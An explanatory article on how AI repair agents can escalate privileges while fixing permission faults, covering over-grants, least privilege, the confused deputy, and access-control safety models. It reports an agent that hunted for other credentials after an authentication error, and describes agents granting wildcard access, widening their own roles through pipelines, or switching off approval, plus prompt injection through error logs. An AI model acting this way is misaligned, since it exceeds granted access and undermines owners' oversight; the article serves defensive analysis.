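# Privilege escalation through automated fixes by AI agents

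## What is an automated fix, and when does it count as privilege escalation?

An automated fix is a change to code, configuration or permissions that an AI agent proposes or applies to clear a reported fault. An agent here is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools in a loop, for example to run a command or query a log, and reading the results. Most automated fixes, such as restarting a server or correcting a misspelt setting, have little to do with security. But some faults occur because the system denied a program access to a file, and one way to clear the error is to grant that access. An agent that can change permissions, or anything that determines them, can clear such a fault and leave someone with more access than before. The fix counts as privilege escalation if that access exceeds what the responsible owner meant to grant.

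### From the alert to the re-test

Automated fixing works in roughly the same way across products. When an alert or bug report arrives, the agent reads the evidence, usually the code and the telemetry (the logs, metrics and traces that a running system records about itself). It then diagnoses the fault, makes a change and tests it. If the fault persists, the agent repeats these steps.

Operations agents do this for services that are already running. Microsoft illustrates the cycle for its Azure SRE Agent with an invented incident. A memory alert fires, and the agent finds memory at 94%, sees no recent deployment, and retrieves a record that a restart fixed the same symptom before. It proposes a restart, a person presses Approve, and memory falls to 42%. The restart changes nobody's rights. But Microsoft's examples of commands the agent can run also include `az role assignment create`, which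 gives an account a set of rights, in the same row as the command that restarts a web application. Apart from a few blocked operations, such as deletions, the agent can do anything that the customer has given its identity permission to do. By default it can only read.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) recently added this kind of write access to its DevOps Agent, which begins investigating when an alert or support ticket comes in. According to AWS's *What's new* page, the agent has been able to create or modify resources at an operator's request since 25 August 2026. The feature is off until a customer enables it.

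Coding agents make repairs by changing files in a repository, whereas operations agents change the live system. The difference shrinks when a team keeps its permission rules in the repository and a deployment pipeline applies them, because editing a file can then change live permissions. According to the *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software security non-profit, the 2026 generation of coding agents runs shell commands, edits files, runs tests and pushes branches without help. Many developers turn on automatic acceptance, so the agent works with their full permissions and hardly any oversight.

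### Who may do what to which resource

Access control consists of the rules that decide such questions and the machinery that enforces those rules. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, offers a still useful picture in which each object that needs protection is surrounded by a wall, with a guard at the door. The guard must know who may enter and be able to identify whoever is at the door.

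In modern terms, the *subject* (Saltzer and Schroeder write "principal") is the person, program or agent that makes the request, and the *resource* is what it requests access to. A *right*, or permission, is one form of access, such as reading or writing. A *policy* is a written set of access rules that the guard checks. A *role* is a named bundle of rights that an administrator can attach to a subject, and a *credential* is what the subject presents to prove its identity, such as a password or key. If no rule allows the request, the guard refuses it and the subject gets an "access denied" error.

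Refusing access by default is one of the principles in the 1975 paper, and the reasoning behind it matters for automated repair. People soon complain when a rule wrongly refuses them access, but they may not notice when a rule wrongly allows it, since normal use does not include trying to reach things that should be off limits. People rarely file a ticket because a service can read too much, so the permission faults that reach a repair agent are mostly faults of too little access.

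### The invoice service

Take a small service that writes invoices. Every night it reads the day's European orders from a storage bucket, which is a named container for files in a cloud. It runs under a role whose policy has a single rule, written here in AWS's notation:

```
{ "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "s3:GetObject",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::orders-eu/*" }
```

The rule lets the role read any file in the bucket `orders-eu` and do nothing else. One night the job fails. The log shows a refused attempt to read a different bucket, `orders-all`, which holds orders from every region, including Europe. An agent picks up the alert and reads the log. It can edit both the service's configuration and the permission files, because the team keeps them in one repository.

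The agent could correct the bucket name in the configuration, assuming it was mistyped. It could add a rule that lets the role read `orders-all`. Or it could rewrite the existing rule with `s3:*` as the action and `*` as the resource, which would allow every storage operation, including deletion, on every bucket. After any of these changes, the job runs again and the re-test passes.

The right repair depends on why the configuration pointed to `orders-all`, and the log does not include the reason.

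| Repair | Rights it adds | Excess if the name was a typing error | Excess if the team meant to switch buckets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the bucket name | None | None | None, but the service reads the wrong bucket |
| Grant read access to `orders-all` | Reading one more bucket | Reading one more bucket | None |
| Grant all access to all buckets | Every operation on every bucket | All of it | All of it except reading `orders-all` |

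The excess in the last two columns is the over-grant, *A* minus *N*, where *A* is the set of rights the fix adds and *N* is the set that clearing the fault requires. A reviewer can read at least the direct part of *A* off the changed file, but *N* is harder to determine. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) face the same problem with a related definition in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*. For a user's request *q*, they posit a minimal set of actions *T<sub>q</sub>* that would fulfil it, and they count any agent action outside *T<sub>q</sub>* as privilege escalation. They concede that only an oracle could supply *T<sub>q</sub>* and that a defender often does not know it in advance.

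Over-grant and escalation usually occur together, but either can occur alone. A fix is an over-grant if it gives more access than the repair needed, and an escalation if it gives more access than the owner intended. An owner who knowingly approves the all-buckets rule for an hour during an outage has accepted an over-grant, but no escalation has taken place. Escalation without over-grant is a worse problem. The owner of the order data may have deliberately kept the invoice service out of `orders-all` for privacy reasons, and the invoice team may have switched buckets without asking. In that case the system was right to refuse access, and even the narrow read rule is an escalation, although it grants only the access the job uses.

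Nor does the type of command settle the matter. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, deleted an inbound firewall rule in front of a test database so that connections failed, and AWS's agent produced a plan that included adding an inbound rule. Putting back a rule that somebody removed by accident is ordinary maintenance. The same command with a wider address range would expose the database to the internet. (In Takayama's test the command never ran, because AWS had not put it on the agent's list of supported actions.)

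### Whose rights grow

A fix can give extra access to the agent, to another account, or to everyone. The agent's own rights grow if, for example, it edits the policy attached to its own role. In the invoice example, the new rule gives the invoice service more access, while the agent's own rights stay the same. (Whether the agent could then act through the invoice service is a question about chains of rights.) A fix can also remove a protection for everyone, by making the bucket public or removing the login check that caused the error. This adds nothing to any named account's list of rights, so reviewers who only compare these lists can easily overlook it.

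A safeguard against one of these may do little about another. AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), the ready-made policy for the DevOps Agent's changes, allows every action on every resource except the actions of nine services that deal with accounts, identities and permissions, where it allows only a few harmless lookups. The exclusion stops the agent from expanding its own role or the invoice service's. It does not cover a bucket's access rules, because those belong to the storage service. According to AWS documentation quoted by Takayama, however, the policy is only an upper limit on the agent's permissions, and an operator must approve each change. The agent then receives credentials for that operation alone, and some operations stay off limits even with approval.

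Older accounts classify privilege escalation by direction. As Ji and colleagues explain, a Unix user who reaches another user's files has escalated horizontally, and one who gains the administrator's powers has escalated vertically. In both cases the user typically exploits a bug. The agent in the invoice example edited the permission file using rights it already had, without exploiting anything.

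### With an outsider and without one

An over-grant can be unprompted, meaning that nobody tried to mislead the agent, or induced by an outsider. Outsiders usually induce one through indirect prompt injection, which is steering an agent through text planted in data it reads. The term goes back to *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), which described attackers who never talk to the application but plant instructions where it is likely to retrieve them. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in 2025 for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's language model to approve it. An error report can carry instructions to a repair agent in the same way, and OWASP lists error traces and log output among the places where they can be planted.

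Ji and colleagues study only induced escalation, and explicitly assume that agents do not escalate unless adversarial input prompts them. That assumption is reasonable for designing a defence against attackers, but it looks wrong as a description of real agents. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives an example adapted from its internal incident log in which an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and, instead of asking for permission, began searching environment variables and configuration files for other credentials. Anthropic attributes such cases to overeager behaviour and honest mistakes. The company's selected anecdotes are evidence that this happens, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

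The two kinds can leave identical lines in the permission file, but they need different defences. A filter that catches every planted instruction would still miss the agent that opened all the buckets as the quickest way to pass the test.

### Least privilege, two keys and the confused deputy

The all-buckets rule violates the principle of least privilege, which says that each program and each user should have only the rights the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder justify the principle first as a limit on the damage from "an accident or error", and mention improper use only afterwards. The principle doesn't depend on there being an attacker, so it also applies to an overeager agent.

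Separation of privilege, an idea credited to Roger Needham, requires two keys instead of one, held by different people or programs, as with a bank's safe-deposit box, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock. Requiring a person's approval before an agent acts is a rough version of this. In Microsoft's documentation, the run mode determines whether the agent has to ask for approval, and permissions determine whether it can reach the resource. The agent can act only when both conditions are satisfied. In autonomous mode it doesn't need a person's approval, so only the permissions restrict it.

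The usual comparison in writing on agent security is the confused deputy, a program that is led to use its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. The name comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at the timesharing company Tymshare. A compiler there collected usage statistics in a file in its home directory, so the staff gave it a licence to write any file in that directory, which also held the billing records. A user who had learned the name of the billing file gave it to the compiler as the place to put debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had a valid licence, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

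Hardy says the compiler "serves two masters". It had authority from the user who ran it and from its licence, and no way to indicate which one it was using for a given file. The comparison fits very well for an agent that reads planted text. The agent's credentials come from its owner, but some of the text it reads comes from a stranger, and the model receives that text in the same stream as the owner's instructions. David C thinks the agent's position is worse than the compiler's because a programmer can repair a classical confused deputy, whereas a language model is "inherently confusable", since it has no internal boundary between instructions and data.

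The confused deputy fits the unprompted over-grant badly, because no outside party is misdirecting the agent. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, later formally defined freedom from such attacks and related it to information-flow integrity, roughly the property that untrusted input does not influence trusted actions. An agent that opens every bucket unprompted would probably pass such a test. The damage also differs. The compiler misused its authority once, on one file, whereas an agent that rewrites a policy passes authority to another subject, which Saltzer and Schroeder call propagation, and the new rights remain after the agent has finished.

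A closer parallel comes earlier in Hardy's story, before the user is involved. The compiler needed to write to only one file, but the staff fixed the access problem by licensing it to write to the whole directory. They acted in good faith, and nobody had deceived them. Hardy says the compiler's code had been correct and "became wrong" when they added the licence. His remedy was to replace the general licence with a capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies the statistics file and authorises writing to it. That would work well for the invoice service. It helps less with the agent, whose job may include editing the permission file, because a token for that file alone would still let the agent write the all-buckets rule.

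## Why can a bug-fixing loop favour granting more access?

An agent that can edit the permission file can clear the error with either the narrow rule or the all-buckets rule. It might pick the all-buckets rule partly because granting too much access doesn't produce an error, unlike granting too little.

If the invoice service's role lacks a right it needs, the nightly job fails and an alert fires, but if the role can delete every bucket in the company, the job runs and no alert fires. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out this asymmetry in 1975, and *Multiview*, a 2023 paper by Shen, Shan and Zhou on diagnosing refused access, describes the same pattern among users today. *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes*, by the same researchers, adds that excess rights can go unnoticed for months, until an attacker uses them. By then the repair loop has already closed the ticket.

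To re-test a fix, the loop repeats the request that failed and stops if it now succeeds. The loop never sends a request that ought to fail unless somebody has added a test that does so.

### Counting the repairs that pass

The argument depends on how permission systems combine rules. IAM, the AWS service that manages permissions, allows a request if and only if at least one rule allows it and no rule denies it (Hall, Ungaro and Eiers, 2025, *CloudFix*).

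Write *A*(*P*) for the set of requests that a policy *P* allows, and add one more allow rule, *s*. Every request that *P* allowed before still has the rule that allowed it, and it still meets no deny rule. So

*A*(*P*) ⊆ *A*(*P* ∪ {*s*})

Removing an allow rule can cause a new refusal, but adding one cannot, so an agent can widen access without breaking anything the permission test checks.

In the invoice service example, suppose the team did mean to switch to `orders-all`, so the only thing missing is the right to read that bucket. Suppose also that the agent can grant any combination of ten rights that the role does not yet have: reading, listing, writing, deleting and changing the access rules on each of two buckets, `orders-all` and `payroll`. That makes 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible grants. A grant passes the test if it includes the one needed right. Each of the other nine can be in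 or out, so 2<sup>9</sup> = 512 grants pass. One of the 512 includes only the needed right, and half include five or more rights that the job doesn't use.

If *k* of *n* possible rights are needed, 2<sup>*n*−*k*</sup> different grants pass, but only one is minimal. Ten is a small value for *n*, since the 282 AWS policies that Hall and colleagues collected mention 664 different actions, not counting the resources those actions apply to.

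The test returns the same result for all 512 grants, so if an agent prefers the minimal one, the preference has to come from somewhere else, such as its training, its instructions or a reviewer. This does not mean that an agent picks among the 512 at random and has one chance in 512 of getting it right. An agent that reads the log and grants exactly the refused request makes the minimal grant on its first attempt.

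### What changes the count

The calculation assumes that the policy has no deny rules and that no test checks for a refusal. (It also treats the ten rights as independent, which is generous, since the right to change a bucket's access rules can lead to the others.)

Suppose the owner of the payroll data has written a rule that denies the invoice role all access to `payroll`. All 512 grants still pass the test, but the five payroll rights no longer have any effect, so the grants lead to only 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 different outcomes, which is a real improvement. But if the deny rule covers reading `orders-all`, none of the 512 grants clears the error. The agent then has to find another repair or weaken the deny rule, which somebody probably wrote on purpose.

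Deny rules seem to be uncommon, at least in policies that people ask for help with. Hall and colleagues took 282 policies from an AWS forum, where users had posted them because something didn't work. Of the 444 statements in those policies, 400 were allow rules and 44 were deny rules, so at least 238 of the policies had no deny rule. Policies that nobody needed help with may look different, and a role can also be subject to a deny rule in a policy that its owner did not post.

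The other assumption is easier to change. Add one test that tries to delete a file from `orders-all` and expects a refusal. The number of passing grants falls from 512 to 256, which looks unimpressive, since 255 over-grants are left. However, the all-buckets rule is no longer among them, and neither is any other wildcard rule that covers deletion in that bucket. A wildcard grants rights in bulk, so one well-placed test is enough to exclude it. Each further test on a different surplus right halves the count again:

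| Tests that expect a refusal | Grants that pass | Over-grants among them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 512 | 511 |
| 1 | 256 | 255 |
| 3 | 64 | 63 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 |

Someone has to decide which requests should fail before writing tests for them. CloudFix, which uses a language model to repair policies, takes a list of requests to refuse as part of its input.

### Why the broad grant is also quicker

An agent has a reason to grant broad access when it doesn't know which right is missing. If a test passes with either a narrow or a broad fix, the test alone gives the agent no reason to prefer either.

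If an error reads only "permission denied" and any one of ten rights could be missing, trying them one at a time takes 5.5 attempts on average. Granting all ten with a wildcard takes one. The difference grows if the job needs several rights, because a program often stops at the first refusal and the agent discovers the next missing right only by running the job again. The wildcard still takes one attempt. An agent with a limit on time or steps, working on a service that is down, has an ordinary practical reason to use it.

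Failed guesses can also accumulate. If the agent grants a permission that doesn't fix the error, the unneeded permission causes no new error that would prompt the agent to remove it. Unless the agent revokes it anyway, it remains in the policy after the agent finds the permission that was missing. After a series of narrow guesses, the policy can grant nearly as much access as a wildcard would.

Hall and colleagues describe human administrators taking the same shortcut. An administrator writes a policy, tries it in a simulator or checks the access logs, and revises it until it works. According to the paper, a common workaround is to start with an overly broad policy, such as one that allows every storage action, so that nothing unexpected fails, and to narrow it afterwards. They call this risky, though they don't measure how common it is. An agent that stops at the first successful test leaves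 the broad access in place. Once the job succeeds, nothing prompts the agent to narrow the access, and each reduction could bring the error back.

### Administrators did this before agents

In *How Do System Administrators Resolve Access-Denied Issues in the Real World?*, Xu and colleagues (2017) studied how administrators respond when a system wrongly refuses access, and whether their fixes allow more access than expected. They analysed 486 real cases, according to *From Paranoia to Compliance*, a 2026 study by Busch, Klostermeyer and colleagues of security questions on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. The cases came from sources including those sites and mailing lists. Shen and colleagues report that in 38.1% of the cases, the administrator cleared the error with an insecure change that granted too much access.

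Xu and colleagues trace many of these mistakes to trial and error, which they blame largely on software that gives too little feedback when it refuses a request. Shen and colleagues cite two more figures from Xu's team that fit this explanation: 87.0% of the administrators checked the logs and only 1.6% looked at the source code, so the log was the main evidence most of them had.

The 38.1% error rate cannot be generalised to all administrators, because people who post on a forum are usually stuck and may be less experienced than colleagues who fixed the same fault without asking. A collection of old cases also cannot establish that poor messages caused the over-granting.

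In the logging study, Shen and colleagues tested that cause directly. They gave 32 working professionals six real problems each, three with the file-transfer server vsftpd and three with the PostgreSQL database. One group saw the original log messages, and the other saw messages with more detail about the refusal. Nothing else differed between the groups. In 96 attempts each, the group with the original messages produced 27 insecure fixes and the other group produced one.

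One of the database problems closely resembles the invoice example. The user needed only REFERENCES, a fairly obscure privilege that the original message did not name. Half of the 16 participants in that group granted ALL privileges on the table, some of them after trying other privileges, such as SELECT or CREATE, that didn't work. The participants were experienced and had spent half an hour reading a guide to the server beforehand, so they had probably heard of least privilege.

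Messages this poor are common in server software. Shen and colleagues found that five widely used programs, at default settings, log nothing at between 14.1% and 64.7% of the places where they refuse access. In PostgreSQL, 64.7% of the existing messages left out the action. An administrator who reads one of these can tell that the database refused access, and perhaps to which table, but not which privilege to grant.

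However, a good message does not always help. Shen (2022), in *Automatic Methods to Enhance Server Systems in Access Control Diagnosis*, describes three participants in another experiment whose log correctly showed that search permission was missing somewhere along a file's path. They pasted the message into a search engine and copied a command from a forum that opened all the directories involved to every user on the machine. In an Apache web server case that Shen and colleagues mention in *Multiview*, the forum answer with the most upvotes was to disable the server's access control completely. Language models learn from a great deal of public text, which presumably includes both answers like these and documentation that warns against them, and it is hard to predict which will influence a given repair more.

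### A tool that turns refusals into rules

Linux administrators can automate this kind of repair without a language model. SELinux, a Linux security layer, labels every process and file, blocks any access its rules don't allow, and logs what it blocks. The command-line tool `audit2allow` reads those log entries and writes rules that would have allowed the blocked requests. An administrator can load the new rules and run the program again.

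Oracle's Linux documentation explains the tool and then tells readers not to reach for it straight away. According to Oracle's *Troubleshooting Access-Denial Messages*, an administrator who sees a refusal should first check whether the files have the wrong labels. Red Hat's *Troubleshooting problems related to SELinux* also starts with labels, and gives an example. An administrator puts a website in `/srv/myweb` instead of the usual directory. The files inherit the general label `var_t`, and SELinux stops the web server from reading them. The right repair is to give that one directory the label for web content. Fed with the logged refusal, `audit2allow` would instead produce a rule along these lines:

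```
allow httpd_t var_t:file read;
```

SELinux would then no longer stop the web server from reading any file labelled `var_t` anywhere on the machine. The website works after either repair.

`audit2allow` can grant too much access even without guesswork or time pressure. It translates a refusal by SELinux into a rule that allows the same operation for the same process label and file label. The log entry accurately records what SELinux refused, but when the fault is in a label, `audit2allow` still adds an allow rule because it can't make any other kind of fix. A language model has an advantage here because it can consider the label too.

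Some administrators go much further than the tool does. According to the wiki of CentOS, a Linux distribution, a strict SELinux policy is hard to write for every circumstance and tends to cause problems, and administrators may disable SELinux rather than resolve them. Disabling it removes every SELinux refusal, including the correct ones.

### Would a capable model not apply least privilege anyway?

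A current model can explain least privilege and will recognise `s3:*` on `*` as bad practice. It can also read code and documentation far faster than an administrator working through a forum thread. These abilities might lead it to choose the narrow rule without being asked, in which case the 511 over-grants would hardly matter.

This objection has considerable merit. When the error identifies the refused request exactly, as it does for the invoice service, an agent that knows the principle can rule out the wildcard. The logging experiment also suggests that much over-granting comes from missing information, which a capable agent can often look up. Only measurements of agents' behaviour can show whether they do so reliably.

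But least privilege is relative to a purpose. It calls for the rights that the job *requires*, and an error message contains only what the program *attempted*. To apply the principle properly, an agent would need to know several things about the invoice service:

| What the agent needs to know | Is it in the error message? | Where else it might be |
|---|---|---|
| Which request the system refused | Yes, in this case | The access logs |
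| Which rule or layer refused it | Not always | The policy files |
| Whether the service should use `orders-all` at all | No | The invoice team, or the history of the configuration file |
| Whether the data's owner meant to keep the service out | No | The owner, or a privacy policy |
| Which rights the service will need on other nights | No | The source code |
| Who else uses the same role | No | The cloud account's settings |

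Even the case in the second row can go wrong. Linux checks ordinary file permissions before SELinux rules, and Red Hat's *Fixing Problems* explains that if the ordinary permissions refuse access, the SELinux rules are not used. An agent that sees only that access was refused may loosen the wrong layer, find that the error persists, and leave the change in place.

A diligent agent can fill in some of the other rows by searching the source code for every bucket the service uses, and it may find a commit message explaining the switch to `orders-all`. The owner's intention is harder to determine. IAM denies access by default, so a missing allow rule looks the same whether somebody left it out deliberately or never thought about it. An explicit deny rule is better evidence of intent, but the forum policies suggest that many policies don't have one.

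Sometimes nobody has written down what the access rules are meant to achieve. Shen argues in the dissertation that even professionals struggle to keep this clear as a system changes. Software may not record configuration changes, engineers and managers misunderstand each other, and administrators leave without documenting what they did. Greater intelligence doesn't let an agent recover a decision that only a former employee remembers, but it can help the agent realise that it doesn't know, and ask.

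The experiments with human administrators can't show how well anyone decides whether a refused user should have access. In the logging study, a fix counted as secure if it granted only the privileges needed to resolve the refusal, so the researchers had already decided that the user should have access. *Multiview*, the tool in the second experiment, reports several ways to resolve a refusal and the access each would allow. Participants made insecure fixes in 2.0% of their attempts with its report and 44.0% without it. In one problem, a student volunteer couldn't open this year's graduate applications. Four of the ten participants without the report added the volunteer to the admissions officers' group, whose members can also read sensitive files such as financial records. The report shows this consequence, but Shen says the tool cannot determine which option fits the organisation's security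 needs and leaves that choice to the administrator.

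## How far can a limited right to make changes reach?

A single edit to a group's membership list gave Shen's student volunteer access to the financial records, and an agent's changes can have similar knock-on effects. An agent's *write scope* is everything it can change directly with its credentials and tools. Its *effective rights* are everything it can come to do through a chain of changes that starts in its write scope. The write scope is easy to look up because somebody had to configure it, but the effective rights have to be worked out and can be far larger.

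### Changes that act as grants

The right to edit policy files and role assignments is the obvious case, since an agent that can edit a role's policy can give that role any right the policy language can express.

Deployment pipelines are easier to overlook. A pipeline is a series of automated steps that starts when somebody changes a repository, for example to test new code and install it on the live system. It often needs strong credentials. The code-hosting company GitHub calls its pipelines Actions workflows, and its *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) warns that they may have access to tokens, secrets or repository permissions. An agent that only edits files may never see those credentials, but the pipeline uses them to act on what the agent wrote. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) adds that everything in an Actions run shares one trust domain,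 which is convenient for predictable scripts but can create "a large blast radius" once an untrusted agent takes part.

An agent can also change what a more privileged service runs. Kubernetes, a system for running programs across a cluster of machines, puts each program in a *pod*, which runs under a *service account*. Pods and service accounts belong to *namespaces*, compartments within the cluster. A repair agent might reasonably be given the built-in role `edit`, which lets it change most objects in a namespace but not view or modify roles. According to Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* (RBAC is role-based access control), the role also lets the agent run a pod as any service account in the namespace and so gain that account's access. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* therefore advises administrators to treat boundaries within a namespace as weak.

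Even read access can let its holder gain further permissions. Kubernetes' built-in `view` role excludes Secrets, the objects that store credentials, because anyone who reads a service account's credentials can act as that account.

An agent may also gain broader powers by changing its own settings. If Microsoft's agent could switch itself to autonomous mode, it would no longer need a person's approval. An agent could also add commands to its own list of permitted commands if the list is kept in a repository it edits. Some of these settings look harmless, such as the namespace labels that some Kubernetes clusters use to choose security rules. The Kubernetes project warns that a user who can edit such a label may be able to select more permissive rules than the administrators intended.

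### The access matrix and the safety question

In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) formally modeled such chains. They described a system's state as an *access matrix*, a table with a row for each subject and a column for each object. Each cell contains that subject's rights to that object.

Suppose the invoice team has tightened the agent's access. It can now edit only the folder `invoices/`, which holds the service's code, configuration and permission file. A pipeline deploys that folder with an administrator role. Part of the matrix looks like this:

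| | `invoices/` | Invoice role's policy | `orders-eu` | `payroll` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair agent | read, write | none | none | none |
| Pipeline | read, write | read, write | read, write | read, write |
| Invoice service | none | none | read | none |

The agent's row grants only modest rights, but in the model, *commands* can change the matrix. A command first checks whether certain cells contain certain rights. If they do, it carries out a list of basic operations, each of which enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. In one of the paper's examples, a command checks that the caller owns a file and then enters *read* in another subject's cell for that file.

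The invoice pipeline fits this form. If the agent has *write* on `invoices/`, and the pipeline has *read* on that folder and *write* on the role's policy, then a command can enter *read* in the invoice service's cell for `payroll`, even though the agent has no right to `payroll` or to the policy.

The *safety question* is whether any sequence of commands, starting from a given matrix, can add a given right to a cell that lacked it. If no sequence can, the starting matrix is safe for that right.

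Almost every useful system fails this test if it is applied literally, because owners can share their files. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest removing trusted subjects from the matrix before applying the test. These are the owner who is about to share something and anyone else the owner trusts not to pass the right on. In the invoice example, that means removing the human administrators but keeping the pipeline, because it deploys any valid file that arrives in the folder and so will pass rights on for anyone who can write there.

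### What undecidability rules out

No algorithm can answer the safety question for every protection system. Harrison and colleagues prove this by showing that an access matrix can simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape.

In their construction, each subject stands for one cell of the tape and owns the next, which keeps the cells in order. Each subject has a right to itself that represents the symbol in its cell. The machine's current state is also a right, held by the subject whose cell the machine is reading. For each possible move, a command checks for the required state and symbol, deletes them and enters their replacements. When the machine moves beyond the tape it has used so far, a command creates a new subject.

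The right that stands for the machine's final state then enters the matrix if and only if the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can predict this for every Turing machine, so none can decide safety for every protection system. The paper also shows that safety is undecidable even for one well-chosen protection system, because one Turing machine can simulate all the others.

This rules out a universal checker, but somebody may still be able to prove that a particular system is safe. The authors compare the problem with ambiguity in grammars: no algorithm can detect it in every grammar, yet one can write a grammar for the programming language Algol and prove it unambiguous. They also found a class of systems for which safety is decidable, in which each command performs a single basic operation, but they call these systems "not terribly realistic". Creating a file and becoming its owner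 already takes two operations. (Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected an error in the analysis of how hard this class is. The original proof had wrongly assumed that removing rights makes no difference.)

The undecidability result does not apply to a company with a fixed list of accounts and resources, because the proof relies on an unlimited supply of new subjects. Such a company has only finitely many possible matrices, so a computer could in principle search them all. But 20 accounts, 50 resources and five rights give 5,000 yes-or-no entries, or 2<sup>5000</sup> possible matrices. Harrison and colleagues show that the problem is PSPACE-complete when no new subjects or objects can be created. This means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and no known method is fast in every case.

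### The take-grant model

The safety question is much easier to answer if the system allows only a few simple kinds of change. *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) studies the take-grant model, which replaces the matrix with a graph. Subjects and objects are points, and an arrow from one point to another carries a list of rights.

*The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System* (Bishop, 1988) sets out the four rules. A subject with the right *take* over another point can copy any right that point has. A subject with *grant* over another point can give that point any right the subject has. A subject can also create a new point and choose which rights to hold over it, and it can remove its own rights.

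If the agent has *take* over the pipeline, it can clearly obtain the pipeline's rights. Less obviously, the pipeline can obtain the agent's rights if both cooperate. Say the agent can read an incident log and the pipeline can't:

1. The pipeline creates a new point, *v*, with *take* and *grant* over it.
2. The agent takes from the pipeline the right to grant to *v*.
3. The agent grants *v* the right to read the log.
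4. The pipeline takes that right from *v*.

So the direction of the arrow does not matter between cooperating subjects. Any group of subjects connected by *take* or *grant* arrows effectively shares its rights, and Bishop calls such a group an *island*. Rights can also pass between islands through passive objects, along certain patterns of arrows called *bridges*. To find out whether a subject can get a right to a file, one looks for somebody who already has that right and a chain of islands and bridges between the two. The search time grows only in proportion to the size of the graph.

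The method works even if subjects can create as many new points as they like. New points can help to pass rights along, as *v* did, but the rules can't produce a right to an old file if nobody already had that right.

This result can therefore apply to a real system without a fixed list of accounts, but only if the system's rules match the model's, which is a demanding condition. *Take* copies any right unconditionally, whereas a cloud permission may hold for one folder or depend on somebody's approval. An analyst can draw a conditional link as a plain *take* arrow and accept some false alarms. The doctoral thesis *Practical Take-Grant Systems* concludes that, with suitable extensions, the model can reveal security flaws in existing systems.

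The assumption that everyone cooperates is too pessimistic about human colleagues but about right for a pipeline that applies every file it receives. It may also be right for a second agent that acts on the first agent's requests. Ji et al. list messages between agents as one of five attack routes.

### Working out effective rights

Effective rights can be defined as a *fixed point*. Let *R*<sub>0</sub> be the rights the agent has directly, and let *G*(*R*) be the rights it could obtain by making any one change that *R* allows. Then repeat

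*R*<sub>*i*+1</sub> = *R*<sub>*i*</sub> ∪ *G*(*R*<sub>*i*</sub>)

until a round adds nothing. The final set is the agent's effective rights. It is a fixed point because another round would leave it unchanged.

In the invoice example, assume that the pipeline applies any permission file in `invoices/`, regardless of which role it names, and that nobody has to approve the change.

| Round | What the agent can newly do | How |
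|---|---|---|
| 0 | Read the logs and edit files in `invoices/` | With its own credentials |
| 1 | Set the policy of any role in the account | It writes a permission file, and the pipeline applies it as administrator |
| 2 | Read, change or delete anything in the account, including `payroll` | It gives its own role a policy that allows this |
| 3 | Nothing | It already has every right |

An agent that can edit one folder can take over the account, even though every component works as its owner configured it.

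Now replace the administrator role with one that can update only the invoice service's code and configuration. In round 1 the agent gains control of what the service runs, and through the service it can read `orders-eu`. Round 2 adds nothing. The agent's effective rights still exceed its write scope, but only by the rights of one small service. The team pays for this, because the agent can no longer fix a genuinely missing permission and has to ask somebody. (Credentials limited to a single task would shrink *R*<sub>0</sub>, and an executor, a separate component that applies only proposals that pass fixed rules, would shrink *G*.)

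The calculation avoids the enormous search by keeping every right the agent gains, even if the real system would later remove it. In Harrison and colleagues' model, commands test only for the presence of rights, so ignoring removals can overstate what the agent can reach but can't understate it. With no removals, a matrix with 5,000 entries can change in at most 5,000 rounds. But removing a deny rule widens access, so an analyst should treat any deny rule the agent can delete as already gone.

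If the agent can create accounts, ignoring removals does not make the safety question decidable. Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model* notes that the question remains undecidable for systems in which rights only accumulate. But the analyst can treat all the accounts the agent might create as one account that has every right any of them could have. This analysis always finishes, though it may raise more false alarms. Undecidability rules out a method that is always exact, but a cautious one is often enough for an owner deciding what to let an agent edit.

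Listing everything that belongs in *G* is harder. An analyst who doesn't know that the `edit` role can run pods as any service account will leave out that link. The calculated set will then be too small, which makes the agent look safer than it is, and the calculation won't reveal the mistake.

Effective rights also matter when measuring an over-grant. Of the 512 grants that passed the test in the earlier example, only one listed all ten rights on `orders-all` and `payroll`. But a role that can change a bucket's access rules can normally give itself the other four rights on that bucket. 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 of the 512 grants include this right for both buckets, so they effectively grant all ten rights. The shortest of these lists only three rights, so a reviewer could easily mistake it for a careful, narrow fix.

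### Kubernetes and granting what one does not have

Kubernetes directly limits which permissions an account can grant. An account can create or change a role only if it already has every permission in that role, over at least the same part of the cluster. For example, someone who can't list Secrets across the cluster can't create a cluster-wide role that allows it. A similar restriction covers *bindings*, which attach a role to a user or service account. In terms of the fixed point, editing roles lets an agent hand out rights it already has but doesn't add to its own.

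Kubernetes normally prevents an account from granting permissions it lacks, with two exceptions. The `escalate` permission lets an account write roles that include such permissions, and the `bind` permission lets it attach such roles.

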